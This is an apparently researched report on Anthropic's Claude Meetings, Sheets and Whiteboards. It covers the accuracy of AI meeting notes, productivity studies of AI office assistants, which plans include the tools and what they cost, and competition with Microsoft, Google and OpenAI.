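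| Model | Claims per summary | Claims judged inaccurate | Reference points missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28 | 12 | 5.3 of 26.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 37 | 16 | 3.2 of 26.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 40 | 18 | 1.2 of 26.4 |

GPT-5.1's summaries left out the least but gave readers the most to check. A colleague who missed the call probably wants the longer summary, while someone who was there may only need the decisions.

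Only about 1% of the claims that the judges marked as inaccurate had changed how certain something was, for example by turning "maybe the 14th" into a fixed date. That's encouraging, but the reference lists also came from AI models, which could have misread the same "maybe". None of these figures measure how often a summary gives a task to the wrong person.

The study also reports that, over two months, the share of thumbs-up ratings from Webex's customers rose from roughly 69% to 81% for notes and from 78% to 82% for action items. These ratings are encouraging, but a reader who wasn't on the call can't mark down a summary for leaving out a decision.

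Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE*, reduced these errors by having the AI extract and rank the facts before writing anything. The severity of inventions and omissions fell by two points on a five-point scale. A team can try a simple version by asking Claude for a list of decisions before asking for the summary.

A second AI can also check the notes. In *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 was good at spotting words credited to the wrong speaker and material from outside the conversation, but moderate to poor at spotting most other errors. GPT-5 was good at spotting missing turns and distorted opinions. Both models are old, but the result suggests having one company's model check notes written by another's. Neither model would catch a misheard "can't", because the error would already be in the transcript it reads.

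### Ten action items

Small error rates add up across a list of action items. If each of ten items has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, all ten are right only about 60% of the time. The chance that all ten are right is about 90% if each item's chance is 99%, and about 35% if it is 90%.

Getting to 95% is already demanding, because Claude has to hear the task correctly, name the right person and describe the task properly in the notes. If these steps are equally reliable and fail independently, each has to succeed about 98.3% of the time.

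In practice, errors cluster. If Claude confuses Dana with a colleague whose voice is similar, it may get four of the ten items wrong. At the same average accuracy, clustering raises the chance of a perfect list above 60%, but the lists with errors have more of them.

A 40% chance of some error is less alarming than it sounds, because it means an average of half a wrong item per meeting. A person taking notes while taking part in the discussion may do no better, though none of these studies compared the AI with one. Reading the list aloud before the call ends would catch many of the mistakes, so the risk is mainly for teams that skip this because the last few lists were fine.

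### Time saved, by the clock and by people's own estimates

The largest randomised trial of an office assistant tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI in Outlook, Word and Teams (Microsoft's video-call program). *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms for six months each, between September 2023 and October 2024. About half, chosen at random, got Copilot. Microsoft's software logged how everyone spent their time, so the results don't depend on people's memories.

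Workers with Copilot spent 1.3 hours less a week on email. Those who used it in at least half the weeks saved an estimated 3.6 hours, or 31% of the time they had spent on email before. They may also have finished documents somewhat faster, especially ones they wrote with colleagues.

Time in meetings didn't noticeably change. Workers had averaged 5.2 hours a week in Teams meetings before the trial, and Copilot added about five minutes, which could easily be chance. Meetings didn't get shorter, and people didn't attend noticeably fewer of them. People used Copilot most in Teams, so they presumably found the summaries useful.

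Dillon and colleagues think this is mainly because one person can change how they handle email, whereas shortening a meeting takes agreement from the others in it. The typical worker in the trial had only one close colleague with Copilot. Workers with more such colleagues didn't cut their meeting time either, but on average only 37% of even their close colleagues had Copilot.

Claude Meetings might do better here, because everyone on the invitation can use the same notes and documents. A team could agree that people with nothing to decide will skip the call and read the meeting page. But the team has to make that change itself, however good the AI is.

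The trial is also old, and AI models have improved a lot since 2024. Copilot was new to everyone who took part. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report, found that only 38% of people with a licence used it in a given week, ranging from 9% at one firm to 75% at another. It also reports that most firms kept their highest-priority workers out of the trial because half the participants would get no licence, so the results may leave out the people who wanted Copilot most.

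Two British government trials from late 2024 also came to different conclusions about Copilot. The Government Digital Service gave it to 20,000 civil servants, who estimated that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade ran a smaller trial with 1,000 licences. Its staff mostly liked Copilot, but the department found no robust evidence that it made them more productive.

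Both can be right, because someone can save 26 minutes on routine writing and use them for something that doesn't show up in the department's output, such as a longer lunch break. But people also misjudge how much time they save. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but thought they had been faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, which were much weaker than today's, but there is little reason to think people have become better at estimating.

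Agarwal and colleagues also have newer data from the software company JetBrains. In an anonymous survey, staff in technical jobs reported that AI coding agents had saved them a median of ten hours in the past week. But the company's records show that in weeks when an engineer used twice as many AI tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more commits (saved changes to the code).

The ten hours may still have been real, because the engineers also used the agents for research, planning and data analysis, which needn't end in a commit. When asked what value the agents had created that week, 59% chose "experiments and learning that have not yet brought tangible value". But a company shouldn't multiply the hours people report by their wages and call the result savings.

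None of these trials measured whether people made better decisions, which could matter more than the time saved. If Claude takes the notes, Dana can concentrate on the discussion and might notice that the hotel is too small. Catching one problem like that could be worth as much as the time saved on a year of notes. But people who know that a transcript exists may listen less carefully. Workers with Copilot were slightly more likely to join meetings late or leave early, which could be a sensible use of their time or a sign that they were less attentive.

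### Work that colleagues have to repair

AI can save its user time but create work for someone else. In September 2025, BetterUp Labs and researchers at Stanford gave the name "workslop" to AI-made work that looks finished but that the recipient has to fix or interpret. In their survey of 1,150 full-time US workers, about 40% said they had received workslop in the past month, and each case took nearly two hours to deal with on average.

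The JetBrains survey found a similar share. Of the 299 people who answered the question, 55% had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, and it took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. Team leads were more likely to have handled it (73%, compared with 50% of everyone else), probably because more people send them things to review.

These surveys are good evidence that the problem is common, but weak evidence of how much time it wastes. Respondents could only suspect that a colleague had used AI, and people may be quicker to suspect it when the work is bad. They also estimated their own hours, the method that seems to exaggerate savings. BetterUp sells coaching to employers, so it has some interest in finding a problem with how people work. Most importantly, neither survey shows how long people spent on colleagues' bad work before AI. They would have spent some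 of those 1.6 hours on confusing reports written without it.

People who use AI also have to check its work. *The Illusion of Relief* (2026) surveyed 44 people in software organisations. More than half said that AI saved them at least four hours a week, but 64% reported invented facts, and 36% said that too much back-and-forth with the AI led to more review. The sample is too small for the percentages to be precise.

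Whether AI meeting notes save time depends a lot on how many people read them. Suppose Dana would need 20 minutes to write short notes on the event meeting. If Claude writes longer notes instead, and five colleagues each spend four extra minutes reading them, the team saves no time. The team would still benefit if Dana's time were scarcer than her colleagues', or if nobody would have written notes otherwise, which is probably the usual case.

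### Can other teams gain as much as programmers?

Ami Vora, Anthropic's product chief, argued at the launch that other office workers could now get what programmers already had. In her report on the event, Forlini warned that the tools could also "create mayhem" or produce material nobody uses.

The JetBrains data give some idea of how much AI use produces no result, even in programming. Weeks in which an engineer made no commits accounted for only 4% of all tokens. But by the researchers' upper estimate, about two fifths of token use had no connection to how much code the engineer produced that week. Some of that was useful research and some was waste, but the two can't be separated in the records. Companies also struggle to tell what they get for their money. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Uber spent its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, and its chief operating officer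 said the link to finished features "is not there yet".

If this is hard to measure for programmers, it will be harder for an events team, which has nothing like commits to count. So Forlini's worry about waste seems reasonable, though nobody has measured how much waste Claude's office tools cause. Notes and drafts that people can correct seem less likely to cause "mayhem". The risk is greater when Claude can act on a mistake, for instance by sending 90 invitations with the wrong date.

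An events team also lacks the automatic tests that make code easier to check. An engineer can write a test that checks that a 20% discount on $50 gives $40, and rerun it after every change. If Claude breaks the discount, the test fails within seconds, and Claude can often fix the problem before anyone looks. The engineer then reviews code that has already passed hundreds of such tests.

There is a right answer for what a set of minutes should say, since people either agreed on May 14 or they didn't. But Claude keeps no audio, so a computer can only compare the minutes with a transcript that may itself be wrong. Sometimes even the people on the call disagree about what they decided. A plan can't be checked against a right answer until the event takes place. The team finds out in May whether $500 a guest was enough, when it's too late to revise the budget.

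The difference is one of degree, though. Tests can't show that a program does what the customer wanted, and plausible but wrong results bother programmers too. When JetBrains staff described what had made them lose time with coding agents, about half of the substantive answers mentioned wrong or low-quality output. Software could also check parts of an office plan, flagging a task without an owner, a deadline after the event, a total that doesn't match its parts, or a decision in the notes with no matching words in the transcript. Teams can ask Claude for these checks now, although a request to an AI is less reliable than a test that runs the same way every time.

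Vora is probably right that other teams can gain a lot, but they are likely to gain more slowly and unevenly than programmers did. Notes for people who were on the call are a good place to start, because those people can spot most mistakes at a glance. A strategy paper for the board is a worse place to start, because an expert may need hours to find its mistakes and could have written the paper in that time.

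A company can test whether Claude Meetings saves its staff time. It could toss a coin each week to decide whether Claude joins a regular meeting, and record how long people spend writing, reading and correcting the notes. Two weeks after each meeting, someone could count how many of the agreed tasks the right person had done. With only a few teams, it would take some months to tell a real difference from chance, but the result would be better evidence for that company than a 2024 trial of Copilot.

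## Who can use the tools and what they cost

A company can run that test only if its plan includes Claude Meetings. Individual subscribers on any paid plan get Claude Sheets and Claude Whiteboards, but not Claude Meetings. The free plan includes none of the three.

| Tool | Individual paid plans (Pro, Max, Ultra) | Team | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sheets | Available | Available, on by default | Available, off until an administrator turns it on |
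| Claude Whiteboards | Available | Available, on by default | Available, off until an administrator turns it on |
| Claude Meetings | Not available | Available, on by default | Available, off until an administrator turns it on |

Anthropic's launch posts list which plans have each tool, but the evidence for the defaults is less direct. For Meetings on Team, らぼまる's *Claude Meetings、ベータ開始 Claudeがビデオ会議に参加* (2026), a Japanese news report, quotes Anthropic as saying that inviting Claude is "available by default" and that an administrator can turn it off. Sugue reports the Enterprise default for Meetings, as does Techkoll's *Anthropic låter Claude delta i Google Meet och slår ihop chatt* (2026), a Swedish report that cites Anthropic's help page. For Sheets and Whiteboards, Vonk, who used Anthropic's launch pages, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Adds Shared Team Tools as Claude Data Leaves Beta* (2026)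 report the same defaults. No source contradicts these reports, but an administrator should still check the settings, since Anthropic can change a default at any time.

In November, Anthropic had already scheduled two such changes. Claude Data was off at launch on Enterprise plans but was due to turn on automatically on November 19, so an administrator who saw everything off on launch day may not have expected it to be on nine days later. On December 1, according to Techkoll, Anthropic was due to merge chat and Cowork for Team customers unless an owner (the most senior kind of administrator) chose to keep them separate. The merger also affects the interactive connectors. Vonk reports that they are rolling out on all plans, but that people see them only once they have the merged version of Claude or their organisation turns it on.

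The Team default for Meetings makes it easy to start, but it also lets an employee add Claude to a call before anyone at the company has thought about consent. A small company that wants to set its own rules first can turn Meetings off until those rules are in place.

Enterprise administrators can turn Meetings on for only part of the organisation by using custom roles, which define what each group of employees can do in Claude. Since May, they have also been able to use these roles to control which connectors a group can use and which actions it can take within each connector. A company could therefore give Meetings to its events team but not to HR, and let the events team search last year's files without giving Claude access to the payroll system. Anthropic describes custom roles as an Enterprise feature, so on a Team plan the switch for Meetings probably applies to everyone.

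### Still only Google Meet

Anthropic says support for other video-call platforms is "coming soon", but it hasn't named them or given a date. Google Meet was still the only supported platform when Sugue reported on the beta on November 16. An undated page from the transcription company Tactiq, *can claude ai take meeting notes*, also lists Zoom and Microsoft Teams as unsupported.

Claude can't join calls through its connectors for Zoom and Microsoft 365. A company that works in Outlook and Teams therefore can't do much with Meetings for now, though it pays the same for its Claude seats as a company that uses Google's software.

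Location seems to matter less. Blake notes that Claude is available in Canada but Anthropic gave no separate Canadian date for Meetings, and らぼまる makes a similar point about Japan.

### Organisations that can't use the Meetings beta

Some organisations can't use Meetings even with the right plan, because of how they have arranged for Anthropic to handle their data. Sugue, Blake and Techkoll all list the same three arrangements. None of them reports a reason from Anthropic, though the reason for one is fairly easy to guess.

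Under **zero data retention**, Anthropic doesn't keep a customer's prompts or Claude's responses after handling the request. Anthropic's *API and data retention*, written for developers who build Claude into their own software, says a feature may qualify if it doesn't need to store prompts or responses. Meetings needs to store them because colleagues open the transcript after the call.

Since January 2026, Anthropic has offered a HIPAA-ready configuration of Enterprise for customers that handle patients' health information. HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, is the US law on how hospitals, insurers and their suppliers handle this information. A supplier that handles it for a hospital has to sign a contract called a business associate agreement. Since July, eligible administrators have been able to review the agreement, download a guide and switch on the configuration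 without Anthropic's help.

A hospital that hasn't switched on the configuration isn't excluded from Meetings, but without the agreement, its staff shouldn't discuss patients while Claude is transcribing. Switching the configuration off to get Meetings would be worse, because the hospital would lose the protection for everything else it does in Claude.

**Customer-managed encryption keys.** Encryption scrambles stored data so that only someone with the key can read it. Anthropic usually holds the key, but some customers keep their own in a service run by a cloud provider such as Amazon or Google, which lets them cut off access to their data by withdrawing the key. Anthropic tells these customers that some features turn off or change when they use their own key, which makes the exclusion unsurprising but doesn't explain it. Perhaps Anthropic hasn't connected the new meeting pages to customers'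 keys yet, in which case this exclusion could end sooner than the one for zero data retention.

The exclusions seem to apply to a whole organisation rather than to particular calls, so a hospital's events staff presumably can't use Meetings even if they never see a patient's record. The hospital could buy them a separate Team plan, but somebody would have to make sure that no one mentioned a patient on their calls.

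The reports don't mention similar exclusions for Sheets or Whiteboards. Both also store a company's work, so a customer with one of these arrangements should ask Anthropic whether the tools are available.

### What one call costs

Suppose the fictional team planning a customer event has a Team plan and adds Claude to an hour-long call. Anthropic charges for different parts of the call in different ways:

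| What happens on the call | What it costs |
|---|---|
| Claude takes notes and saves a transcript | Nothing extra during the beta |
| Dana asks which hotels the team has mentioned, and Claude answers in writing | Nothing extra during the beta |
| Dana asks what last year's event cost, and Claude looks it up in a connected tool | Counts against the plan's usage |
| Claude writes up the plan and builds a whiteboard | Free through February 10, 2027 |

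Dana's two questions look similar to the people on the call, but Claude can answer the first from what it has just heard and has to search the company's files for the second. Claude's request for permission to use a tool is therefore a sign that an answer may cost something. The sign is unreliable, because Claude may not ask again when Dana types a later question.

A lookup "counts against the plan's usage", and the effect depends on the plan. A Team seat includes a limited amount of usage, so each lookup leaves a little less for other work that week. Most people wouldn't notice one lookup, but someone who already reaches the limit might. Blake says connected tools "can add charges", presumably when a company has chosen to pay for usage beyond the allowance.

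On Enterprise, each lookup may add to the bill. Tactiq describes Enterprise usage as billed at API rates, the prices developers pay for each token, with no fixed monthly cap. If a lookup cost 20 cents (an invented figure), five of them on a call would cost a dollar, and a company with 3,000 such calls a month would pay $3,000 for lookups. Enterprise administrators can set spending limits. A beta feature from early November also lets eligible organisations tag projects with their own cost codes and see most of the spending under each code, but it isn't clear whether that spending includes what Claude uses on calls.

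Some requests don't fit a single row of the table. If Dana asks Claude to put last year's cost in the plan, Claude is making a document, which is free, but using a connected tool to do it, which isn't. The lookup probably counts toward an allowance and the writing doesn't, but the published rules don't cover this case or specify whose allowance a lookup uses. It would make sense to use Dana's, since Claude is searching with her permission.

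According to Dynamic Business, Sheets and Whiteboards normally count toward usage limits. A whiteboard that Claude builds during the call doesn't count until February, but the same board would count if Dana asked for it in an ordinary chat the next morning. Changes made to the first board after the call probably count too. This gives teams a small reason to ask for the documents they need before the call ends.

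### What the plans cost

For most companies, the seats will cost more than anything Claude does on a call. These were the US prices in November 2026, according to Dynamic Business:

| Plan | Paid monthly | Paid yearly, per month | Includes Meetings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | About $17 | No |
| Ultra | $200 | No yearly price given | No |
| Team, Standard seat | $25 | $20 | Yes |
| Team, Premium seat | $125 | $100 | Yes |
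| Enterprise | Custom pricing | Custom pricing | Yes, once an administrator turns it on |

Blake gives the same prices for the Standard seat, and according to both sources, a Team plan needs at least two seats. So the cheapest way to get Meetings is $50 a month, or $480 for a year paid in advance. A freelancer on Pro would pay more than twice as much as now, half of it for a seat that may go unused. Most of a freelancer's calls are with clients, and Claude stays off calls with outside guests unless the freelancer changes that setting.

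An events team of eight would pay $200 a month for Standard seats. Each member probably needs one, because colleagues open the meeting page in Claude and edit the documents there. With only two seats, one person could still add Claude to every call to take notes, but the team would lose much of the advantage of working on the plan together.

A Premium seat costs five times as much as a Standard seat. Both include Meetings, so the tool is not a reason to buy Premium. Premium is more likely to suit someone who does a lot of other work with Claude and keeps reaching their usage limit.

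Dynamic Business reports that verified research groups can get up to 25 discounted seats with annual billing, with Standard seats free and Premium seats at $15 a month. A laboratory that already uses Google Meet could therefore try all three tools for free.

The price of Enterprise is less clear. Since February 2026 Anthropic has let organisations buy it on its website without talking to a salesperson, and those buyers presumably see a standard price before they pay. The term "custom pricing" suggests that Anthropic also negotiates prices, probably for larger contracts.

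Tactiq gives a minimum of 20 seats for Enterprise, but its page is undated and may be old. The page also describes Team as a plan for 5 to 150 people, whereas both November sources give a minimum of two. If the upper limit of 150 still applies, a company with more than 150 people has to buy Enterprise to give everyone a seat, and its administrator then has to turn on all three tools.

### After February 10

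Documents, boards and other artifacts that Claude makes on a call are free until February 10, 2027, 90 days after the Meetings beta opened. Notes, transcripts and simple answers are free "during the beta", but Anthropic hasn't said when the beta will end. If it lasts into the spring, a team could get free notes from a call but have to pay for a plan Claude writes on the same call.

Anthropic hasn't announced what the documents will cost. The simplest change would be to count them against the plan's usage, as it already does with boards and sheets that people request in a chat. A Team customer would then pay nothing extra unless its staff reached their limits, while an Enterprise customer paying for each token would pay more from its next bill. Anthropic could also charge separately for Meetings, or keep the documents free to attract customers.

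The cost of the notes is the bigger unknown. Claude has to follow an entire call to write them, even if nobody asks it anything, so a company with auto-join on could use Claude heavily without anyone making a request. If Anthropic started counting note-taking against usage, companies would have to decide which calls needed notes.

This uncertainty is a reason not to pay for a year of Team just to get Meetings. A Standard seat costs $240 for a year paid in advance, which saves money over monthly billing only if the company keeps the seat for at least ten months. A company that wants Claude mainly for other work can take the annual discount, while one buying seats for Meetings could pay monthly, at $5 more per seat each month, until it knows the new terms.

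## Competition with Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and meeting-software firms

Most companies that consider Claude's office tools already pay for Microsoft 365, which includes Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, or for Google Workspace, which includes Gmail, Google Sheets and Google Meet. Microsoft and Google also sell AI assistants, Copilot and Gemini, that work inside these programs. Anthropic competes with both assistants, but its own tools depend on much of the same Microsoft and Google software.

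Simons (2026), in *Claude now has its own workplace tools*, calls Claude Sheets "effectively an Excel and Google Sheets rival". Nicholas Lin, who leads Anthropic's products for office work, describes Sheets more modestly in *微软股价跳水，Anthropic上市前夕推出AI办公套件* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社. Lin says Sheets is fairly basic for now and not aimed at financial modelling, and that Microsoft's and Google's products have their place, especially in more complex corporate work.

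| | Anthropic | Microsoft | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | Claude Sheets, plus add-ins for Excel and Google Sheets | Excel with Copilot | Google Sheets with Gemini | ChatGPT makes and edits spreadsheet files |
| Boards | Claude Whiteboards | Microsoft Whiteboard | None of its own since 2024 | None reported |
| Live calls | Claude joins Google Meet | Copilot in Teams | Gemini in Meet | ChatGPT can record a call on the user's computer |
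| Company data | Claude Data | Power BI with Copilot | Looker with Gemini | ChatGPT makes visuals from company information |
| Own video-call service | No | Teams | Meet | No |

### Spreadsheets and boards

Claude Sheets is the weakest of the three spreadsheets. Excel and Google Sheets both have pivot tables and protected ranges, which it lacks, and Google Sheets allows at least 10 million cells, a hundred times as many as Claude Sheets. Copilot and Gemini can also build a hiring budget from a prompt, and a manager can then protect the total without moving the file.

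For a company with years of Excel workbooks, it makes more sense to compare Copilot with Claude for Excel, since both work in the same file. Microsoft has offered Claude models in some Copilot features since late 2025, so the customer may end up using Claude with either product.

The case for Claude Sheets is stronger when the spreadsheet is one step in a longer piece of work. The team planning the customer event could turn its whiteboard into a budget and then ask about it on the next call. Microsoft and Google can do some of this within their own programs, so the advantage is probably largest for teams that would start from a conversation with Claude anyway.

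Google closed Jamboard, its whiteboard program, at the end of 2024 and pointed customers to FigJam, Lucidspark and Miro. The makers of all three now offer connectors for Claude. Google evidently didn't think a whiteboard was worth maintaining, but Jamboard predated AI that could sort the notes or turn a board into a plan. Anthropic seems to be betting that these abilities make whiteboards more useful, though a team that only wants to draw together has little reason to leave Miro.

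### Calls

Simons points out that Anthropic was late to offer a meetings tool. Gemini can take notes in Google Meet, and Copilot can summarise a Teams call in progress.

Microsoft and Google have an advantage that Anthropic can't easily match, because they run the calls. Google doesn't need a host to admit Gemini to Google Meet, while Claude may have to wait with other automated participants. The owner of a calling service also knows which account each voice comes from, which should help it avoid crediting remarks to the wrong person. It can also offer a recording alongside the notes, so a team can play back a word that the transcript got wrong, whereas Claude keeps no audio.

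Another feature makes Google's notes easier to check. *What's new in Meet*, a training firm's page, describes timestamps in the notes that open the transcript at the matching moment. A colleague who reads "Event date: May 14" could click the timestamp and find the "maybe" in the transcript. Anthropic hasn't described a similar link in Claude's notes.

Claude's strength is the work it can do during the call, such as drafting the event plan or looking up last year's cost. Microsoft has a similar tool in Facilitator, a Teams agent that writes shared notes during a meeting and answers questions in the chat. Claude's advantage may therefore not last long, and it matters most to teams whose files are spread across several companies' apps.

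Claude Meetings works only on Google Meet, and most companies that pay for Google Meet already get Gemini's notes with it, so Claude has to offer them more than notes. Microsoft's customers might be easier to win because they often have to buy Copilot separately, but Claude can't join Teams calls yet.

### Company data, and what OpenAI released

Claude Data competes with Power BI and Looker, Microsoft's and Google's programs for charts and dashboards. One of the data warehouses it connects to, BigQuery, belongs to Google, so a company that switches from Looker to Claude Data may still pay Google to store its data and run its queries.

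Both older programs have gained features for large companies over the years, such as detailed rules on who can see which row of a table. Claude Data is easier to justify for quick questions and for companies that keep their records in systems from different suppliers.

Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Workplace Features To Take On Microsoft and Google* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI had unveiled a series of workplace tools a few weeks before Anthropic's November launch. The tools let people work with ChatGPT to create presentations and visualise company information, among other things.

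Those two functions resemble Claude Slides and Claude Dashboards, which Anthropic had released in September and October, so neither company was far ahead. OpenAI handles calls differently from Anthropic. Its recording feature, introduced in 2025, captures a meeting through the user's own computer and turns it into notes, so it works with any calling service. But colleagues can't ask ChatGPT questions in the call's chat, and they may not know it is recording unless the user tells them.

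Meta is taking a different approach with its Muse agent, which builds small apps for particular tasks as they are needed, according to the same TechCrunch report. The event team might get a guest-list app instead of a spreadsheet with a column for replies. Anthropic's custom artifacts, such as account trackers and project status boards, are a similar idea. If people come to prefer these apps, it will matter less that Claude Sheets has fewer functions than Excel. Finance departments seem unlikely to switch, though, because they can inspect a table but not such an app.

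### What each assistant adds to the bill

Google has included Gemini in its business plans since January 2025, when it raised the price of a typical plan by about $2 per person a month. Microsoft launched Copilot for businesses at $30 per person a month on top of a Microsoft 365 subscription, and in December 2025 added a $21 version for companies with fewer than 300 users. Both companies may have changed their prices since.

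At those prices, this is what 100 people would cost for a year, on top of the email and office programs the company already has:

| Assistant | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|
| Gemini, for a Google Workspace customer | Nothing beyond the existing plan |
| Claude Team, Standard seats paid yearly | $24,000 |
| Copilot, version for smaller companies | $25,200 |
| Copilot, original price | $36,000 |

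Claude costs almost the same as the cheaper Copilot, so customers are unlikely to choose between them on price. A Google customer has a harder choice, because instead of paying $24,000 for Claude it can use something it has already bought.

Neither company can cancel its existing subscription if it buys Claude, because Anthropic has no email or calling service to replace the one it has. But since January 2026 every Standard seat on a Team plan has also included Claude Code, according to Anthropic's release notes. A company that bought seats for its programmers can try Sheets at no extra cost, which may bring Sheets into offices more easily than any comparison with Excel.

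### Rivals that supply and own part of Anthropic

Microsoft and Google are both investors in Anthropic. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion, and Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Google has invested since 2023 and held about 14% of Anthropic, without voting rights, according to court documents reported in early 2025. Anthropic has raised much more money since, so the percentage has probably changed. In October 2025 Anthropic also announced a deal for up to a million of Google's AI chips, worth tens of billions of dollars.

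These agreements reduce the competition but do not end it. When an office worker asks Claude for a budget, some of what the worker's employer pays Anthropic may go to Microsoft or Google for computing. Either company would presumably still rather sell its own assistant and have the customer relationship too.

VentureBeat's *Anthropic gives Claude shared context across Microsoft Excel and PowerPoint* reported in March 2026 that Claude partly powers Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft product for handing tasks to AI. Anthropic therefore also earns some money from a product that competes with its own Cowork. *Partner und Rivale zugleich* (2026), a German article for investors, describes Anthropic as attacking Microsoft's core business in office software while remaining an important partner.

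The add-ins for Excel and PowerPoint also tie the companies together. A customer can run them through its existing account with Microsoft's, Google's or Amazon's cloud instead of subscribing to Claude. This can spare the customer a new contract and security review, and it gives the cloud provider a share of the business. Claude for Excel requires Excel, so when Anthropic recommends the add-in for complicated spreadsheets, it is recommending that customers keep paying Microsoft.

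Claude Meetings is more exposed because it works only on a competitor's service. If Google stopped admitting outside assistants to calls, Claude Meetings would stop working. Google has reasons not to do this. Many of its customers use other note-takers and would complain, regulators might see a ban as an abuse of Google's position, and Google owns part of Anthropic. But even without a ban, Google could make Claude inconvenient enough that some teams settle for Gemini, for example by showing a more alarming warning when Claude asks to join or by adding one more click for the host.

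Support for other platforms would make Anthropic less dependent on Google. But if the next one is Teams, Microsoft would be in the same position as Google is now. Zoom might be a more comfortable partner, since it invested in Anthropic in 2023 and already offers a connector. Zoom says people can use the connector to search their past meetings from Claude and find where a topic was discussed in a recording. But Zoom also has its own AI assistant, so it too would have something to lose from the partnership.

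### Note-taking firms as partners

Anthropic plans to let customers send transcripts to Gong, Granola, Fireflies.ai and Otter, as well as to Attention, another company that analyses sales calls. All five would receive transcripts from a product that does some of the same work.

Claude Meetings overlaps least with Gong and Attention. Sales managers use Gong to compare hundreds of customer calls and see, for example, which deals are at risk or what successful salespeople do differently. Claude Meetings doesn't join calls with outsiders by default, so it misses most of the calls that matter to these companies. Its transcripts of internal meetings would give Gong more to analyse but wouldn't replace Gong.

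Granola, Fireflies.ai and Otter face a greater threat, since many of their customers mainly want a transcript and a summary. An organisation with Claude seats gets both at no extra charge during the beta, and may question paying for a second note-taker. These firms still have libraries of past meetings and support for calls that Claude can't join.

Fireflies.ai and Granola were both connected to Claude before Meetings existed. Anthropic's *Fireflies* lists three actions, all of which only read information, such as fetching a transcript. Anthropic lists many more for Granola, including one that creates a meeting note from a transcript and another that updates a summary. So Claude can apparently already put a transcript into Granola, but Fireflies.ai would need to add an action for that.

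These companies have a reason to help a competitor. Refusing wouldn't stop their customers from using Claude Meetings and would only leave gaps in the customers' libraries. A library with half of a team's meetings is much less useful than a complete one. If a customer sends everything to Otter, Otter may keep the subscription even though Claude took some of the notes. The risk is that customers value storing transcripts less than making them, and Claude can also search its own meeting pages.

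Tactiq, which transcribes calls in the browser, shows how a smaller firm might earn money from Claude's success. Chan suggests using both products, with Tactiq covering the calls Claude can't join. Tactiq's connector works on any Claude plan, but customers need at least Tactiq's Team plan before Claude can read their full transcripts. Claude users who want to ask about old meetings might therefore buy a more expensive Tactiq plan. This works as long as Claude can't join Zoom and Teams calls, but Anthropic has said it is working on other platforms.

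### Can Anthropic win office users?

The best argument for Anthropic is that few companies keep all their work with one supplier. An event team might have its invoices in Microsoft's SharePoint, its tasks in Asana and its discussions in Slack, and someone checking whether the caterer has been paid may need all three. Copilot and Gemini can also reach some outside apps, but Microsoft and Google each have a reason to make their own programs work best. Anthropic has a smaller office suite to protect, though that suite grows with each tool it adds.

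In practice, Claude's usefulness across those apps depends on access that their owners grant and can withdraw. Anthropic's *Microsoft 365* says the connector respects all existing permissions, so Claude can search SharePoint, Outlook and Teams only where the user could. Even when administrators have allowed it to make changes, it can read Teams messages but not send them. The Salesforce plugin announced in September is open only to organisations that Salesforce approves.

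Anthropic can also argue that owning the office suite hasn't guaranteed Copilot's success. In the Copilot trial described earlier, most people with a licence didn't use it in a given week, though that was in 2023 and 2024. *Shareholders say Microsoft’s AI story doesn’t match reality as Azure's growth plateaus* (Okemwa, 2026) reports a lawsuit alleging that Microsoft gave investors too rosy a picture of Copilot, though this isn't evidence that people dislike the product. According to the German article *Angriff auf Anthropic* (2026), Microsoft combined programming, office work and AI agents in one app in September 2026 to catch up among business customers.

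Anthropic also has to compete with the habits and contracts of people who already have a spreadsheet program. A company might have signed a three-year agreement with Microsoft, trained its staff in Excel and built its monthly accounts on workbooks with macros. Its customers and auditors will probably send Excel files whatever it uses internally. For such a company, Claude Sheets would be one more place to look for things. Individuals can start using Claude without solving any of this, but a team can move its shared work only if almost everyone agrees.

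Administrators also need to trust the supplier. They have spent years setting up Microsoft's or Google's rules on who can open which files, and storing documents in Claude means redoing some of that work. They may also remember that Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, after the US government intervened, and restored it on July 1. Other Claude models remained available, so most office work could have continued, but a company choosing where to keep its documents will want to know what would happen to them if a similar suspension affected more than the newest models.

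In the week after the launch, The Information's *Microsoft Data Shows Claude Is Stalling Against Copilot in Office* reported on Microsoft's internal figures on the use of features that let people work with Claude inside Office apps, for tasks such as sorting email. The figures suggest that Claude has so far been less of a threat to Microsoft than the company's investors thought.

This counts against Anthropic, since Claude has been available in Excel for a year and these users should be the easiest for it to reach. But the data come from its competitor, and they measure Claude use only inside Microsoft's programs. Someone who stops opening Excel and asks Claude for a budget instead would not be counted as a Claude user in Office. The figures also came far too early to reflect how many teams adopt Sheets or Meetings.

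Anthropic seems most likely to do well in small companies and new teams that have few old files, and in companies where programmers have already introduced Claude. Replacing Excel in a large finance department looks much harder, and Lin's comments suggest that Anthropic isn't trying to do that yet. Anthropic could still take a lot of business from Copilot without taking any from Excel. A customer that keeps Microsoft 365 but replaces Copilot with Claude doesn't have to convert any files, and Microsoft loses up to $30 per person a month.

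### Why Microsoft's shares fell on November 10

Investors seemed to take the threat seriously. Microsoft's shares fell quickly after the announcement, by as much as 3.5%, according to *AI丨Anthropic推出辦公室工具 微軟股價即挫* (2026) in the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報. They closed 2.2% lower, 财联社 reported. International Business Times' *Microsoft Stock Fell After Anthropic Launches Claude Sheets to Rival Excel* (2026) connected the fall to growing competition with Microsoft 365 and Copilot.

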